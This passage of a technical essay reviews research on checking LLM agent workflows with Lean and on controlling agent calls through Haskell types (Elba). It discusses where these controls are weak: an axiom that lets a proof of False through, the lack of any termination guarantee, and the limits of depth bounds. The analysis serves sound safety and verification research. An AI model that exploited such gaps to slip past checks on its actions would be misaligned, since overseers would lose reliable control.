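def impossible : SemanticWorkflowNode :=
  { baseNode := default
    precond  := fun _ => True
    postcond := fun _ _ => False }

theorem anything : False :=
  (llmExecAxiom impossible (fun _ => none) trivial).elim fun _ h => h
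```

The axiom yields a state in which `False` holds, and every other statement follows from that. The early Agda work on taxi and block plans had the same weakness when an axiom about consistent states was combined with an action that had contradictory effects. This weakness probably didn't affect Wang and colleagues' experiments, because the checker produces its printed verdicts by comparing required conditions with available ones. It would matter if a host accepted proofs about workflows from the model that wrote them. A safer axiom would cover only the steps of one workflow, and only if their postconditions can be true.

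The conditions can also be wrong, because a language model derives them from the instructions. The researchers manually reviewed all 1,460 conditions in the 12 workflows of their main experiment and found 36 errors, all of them conditions that were too weak. Correcting them changed none of the 12 verdicts.

### Did the checking improve the workflows?

For the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 40 workflows. For each of two kinds of task, the researchers drew three workflows that passed the check and three that failed it, and five other models carried them out. All the workflows had already passed the workflow language's own checker.

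| Task | Passing workflows | Failing workflows | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 58.3% | 43.5% | 14.8 points |
| 100 questions from ELAIP-Bench (understanding AI papers) | 36.6% | 27.5% | 9.1 points |

The average difference is 11.94 percentage points. GLM-5, one of the five models, scored 40.7 per cent with three workflows that passed and 29.0 per cent with three that failed. This comparison alone doesn't show that the conditions matter, because a workflow that passes may be better written in other respects. Three workflows per group is also a small sample. The published confidence intervals seem to come from resampling the problems, in which case they don't account for the variation from choosing different workflows. The pattern did hold in a repetition with 40 workflows written by GPT-5.4.

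A smaller experiment gives better evidence of cause, because Wang and colleagues changed only the reported defect in each of two failing workflows. In a software workflow, the steps couldn't see the earlier conversation that their instructions referred to. Changing the type of step so that each one could see it raised GPT-5.2's score from 52 to 62 per cent and GLM-5's from 48 to 60. In a workflow for the paper questions, the last step received judgments on each answer without the reasons for them. Passing the reasons on raised GLM-5's score from 22 to 43 per cent.

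Even so, the gain may have little to do with Lean. When the researchers removed the conditions that concern a workflow as a whole, the number of failing workflows for the paper questions fell from 21 to 8. One of these conditions, which amounts to advice about multiple-choice questions, requires a workflow to judge the answer options independently of one another. An ordinary program could compare such conditions once somebody had written them down, but Wang and colleagues didn't test the same conditions with a simple script in place of Lean. They did compare their check with a language model, GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, which on average scored the failing software workflows higher than the passing ones.

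A companion method, LeanEvolve, rewrites a workflow after a failed run and then retries the problem. It raised the average score on the software problems by 7.47 points, from 56.9 to 64.4 per cent. Excluding rewrites that a model made without Lean4Agent's diagnosis, the gain was 5.07 points. The retries often included error messages from failed tests, and there was no comparison with running the old workflow a second time.

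The comparison is fairer on the paper questions, because both kinds of rewriting got a second attempt there. The researchers report that on 20 questions that had gone wrong, rewriting with the diagnosis solved 7 percentage points more than rewriting without it, a difference of between one and two questions.

### Agent calls with a result type and a depth limit

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) makes the agent a function in a typed language. In its Haskell system, Elba, a developer writes `agent definitions prompt` where a program needs a result. The model receives the prompt, the functions it may use and the required type, and writes a Haskell expression of that type. If the expression fails the type check, the model receives the error and tries again, and nothing runs until the check succeeds.

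The type also restricts the plan's actions. A developer could define a type `BillingIO` whose only operations are fetching invoices and sending reminders, and ask for a `BillingIO Int`. An expression that deleted a file would have the wrong type. The developer can also hide the constructor of `Invoice`, so that invoices can only come from the billing system. This would prevent the plan from sending a reminder for a made-up invoice, which the Agda version allows. Zhou and colleagues used the same technique for bibliographies. Elba's agents produced no false citations among 925, while an ordinary agent with a web search tool produced 19 among 1,002.

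The generated code may call `agent` again and pass on what it has found. For example, an agent could read a page of invoices before another call determines the next step. Meijer's workflows are complete before any data arrives, but here a checker examines each piece of code just before it runs, and nobody sees the whole sequence in advance.

In the paper's formal model, every agent call carries a result type t and a depth n:

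```
agentₜⁿ : Defs → Prompt → Option t
```

At depth 0 the call returns `Nothing`. At a greater depth, the model writes a program whose own agent calls have a lower depth, and the call returns `Nothing` if that program fails the type check. The call's type includes an `Option`, so the caller has to handle a missing result, which λ_A's fix₀ doesn't require. The Haskell function has no `Option` in its type and raises an error during the run if the model repeatedly fails to write well-typed code. The error occurred in 7 of 2,688 runs, and runs averaged 0.13 retries. The programs mostly combine functions that the developer supplied, so the low retry rate isn't evidence that models could as easily write recursions that a termination checker accepts.

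The depth limits how deeply calls can nest but doesn't limit the total number of calls. If every program made two further agent calls, 20 levels would again produce 1,048,575 programs. A program could also call an agent inside an endless loop, or run forever without calling anything, because Haskell isn't a total language. Zhou and colleagues describe computations of their restricted types as ones that "eventually produce a value", but Haskell's types don't guarantee this.

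Their main theorem states that if the types of the host language guarantee some property of a program's tool calls, the guarantee still holds when the program contains agent calls. This doesn't ensure termination, because a program that runs forever without making further tool calls can make the same tool calls as one that stops. The paper's conclusion lists termination as a possible extension.

A stricter compiler would not be enough to replace Haskell with a total language, because the proof relies on a function in the host language that evaluates generated code, and a total language can't contain such a function for all of its own programs. As with `exec`, a total version could have the runner evaluate the generated code.
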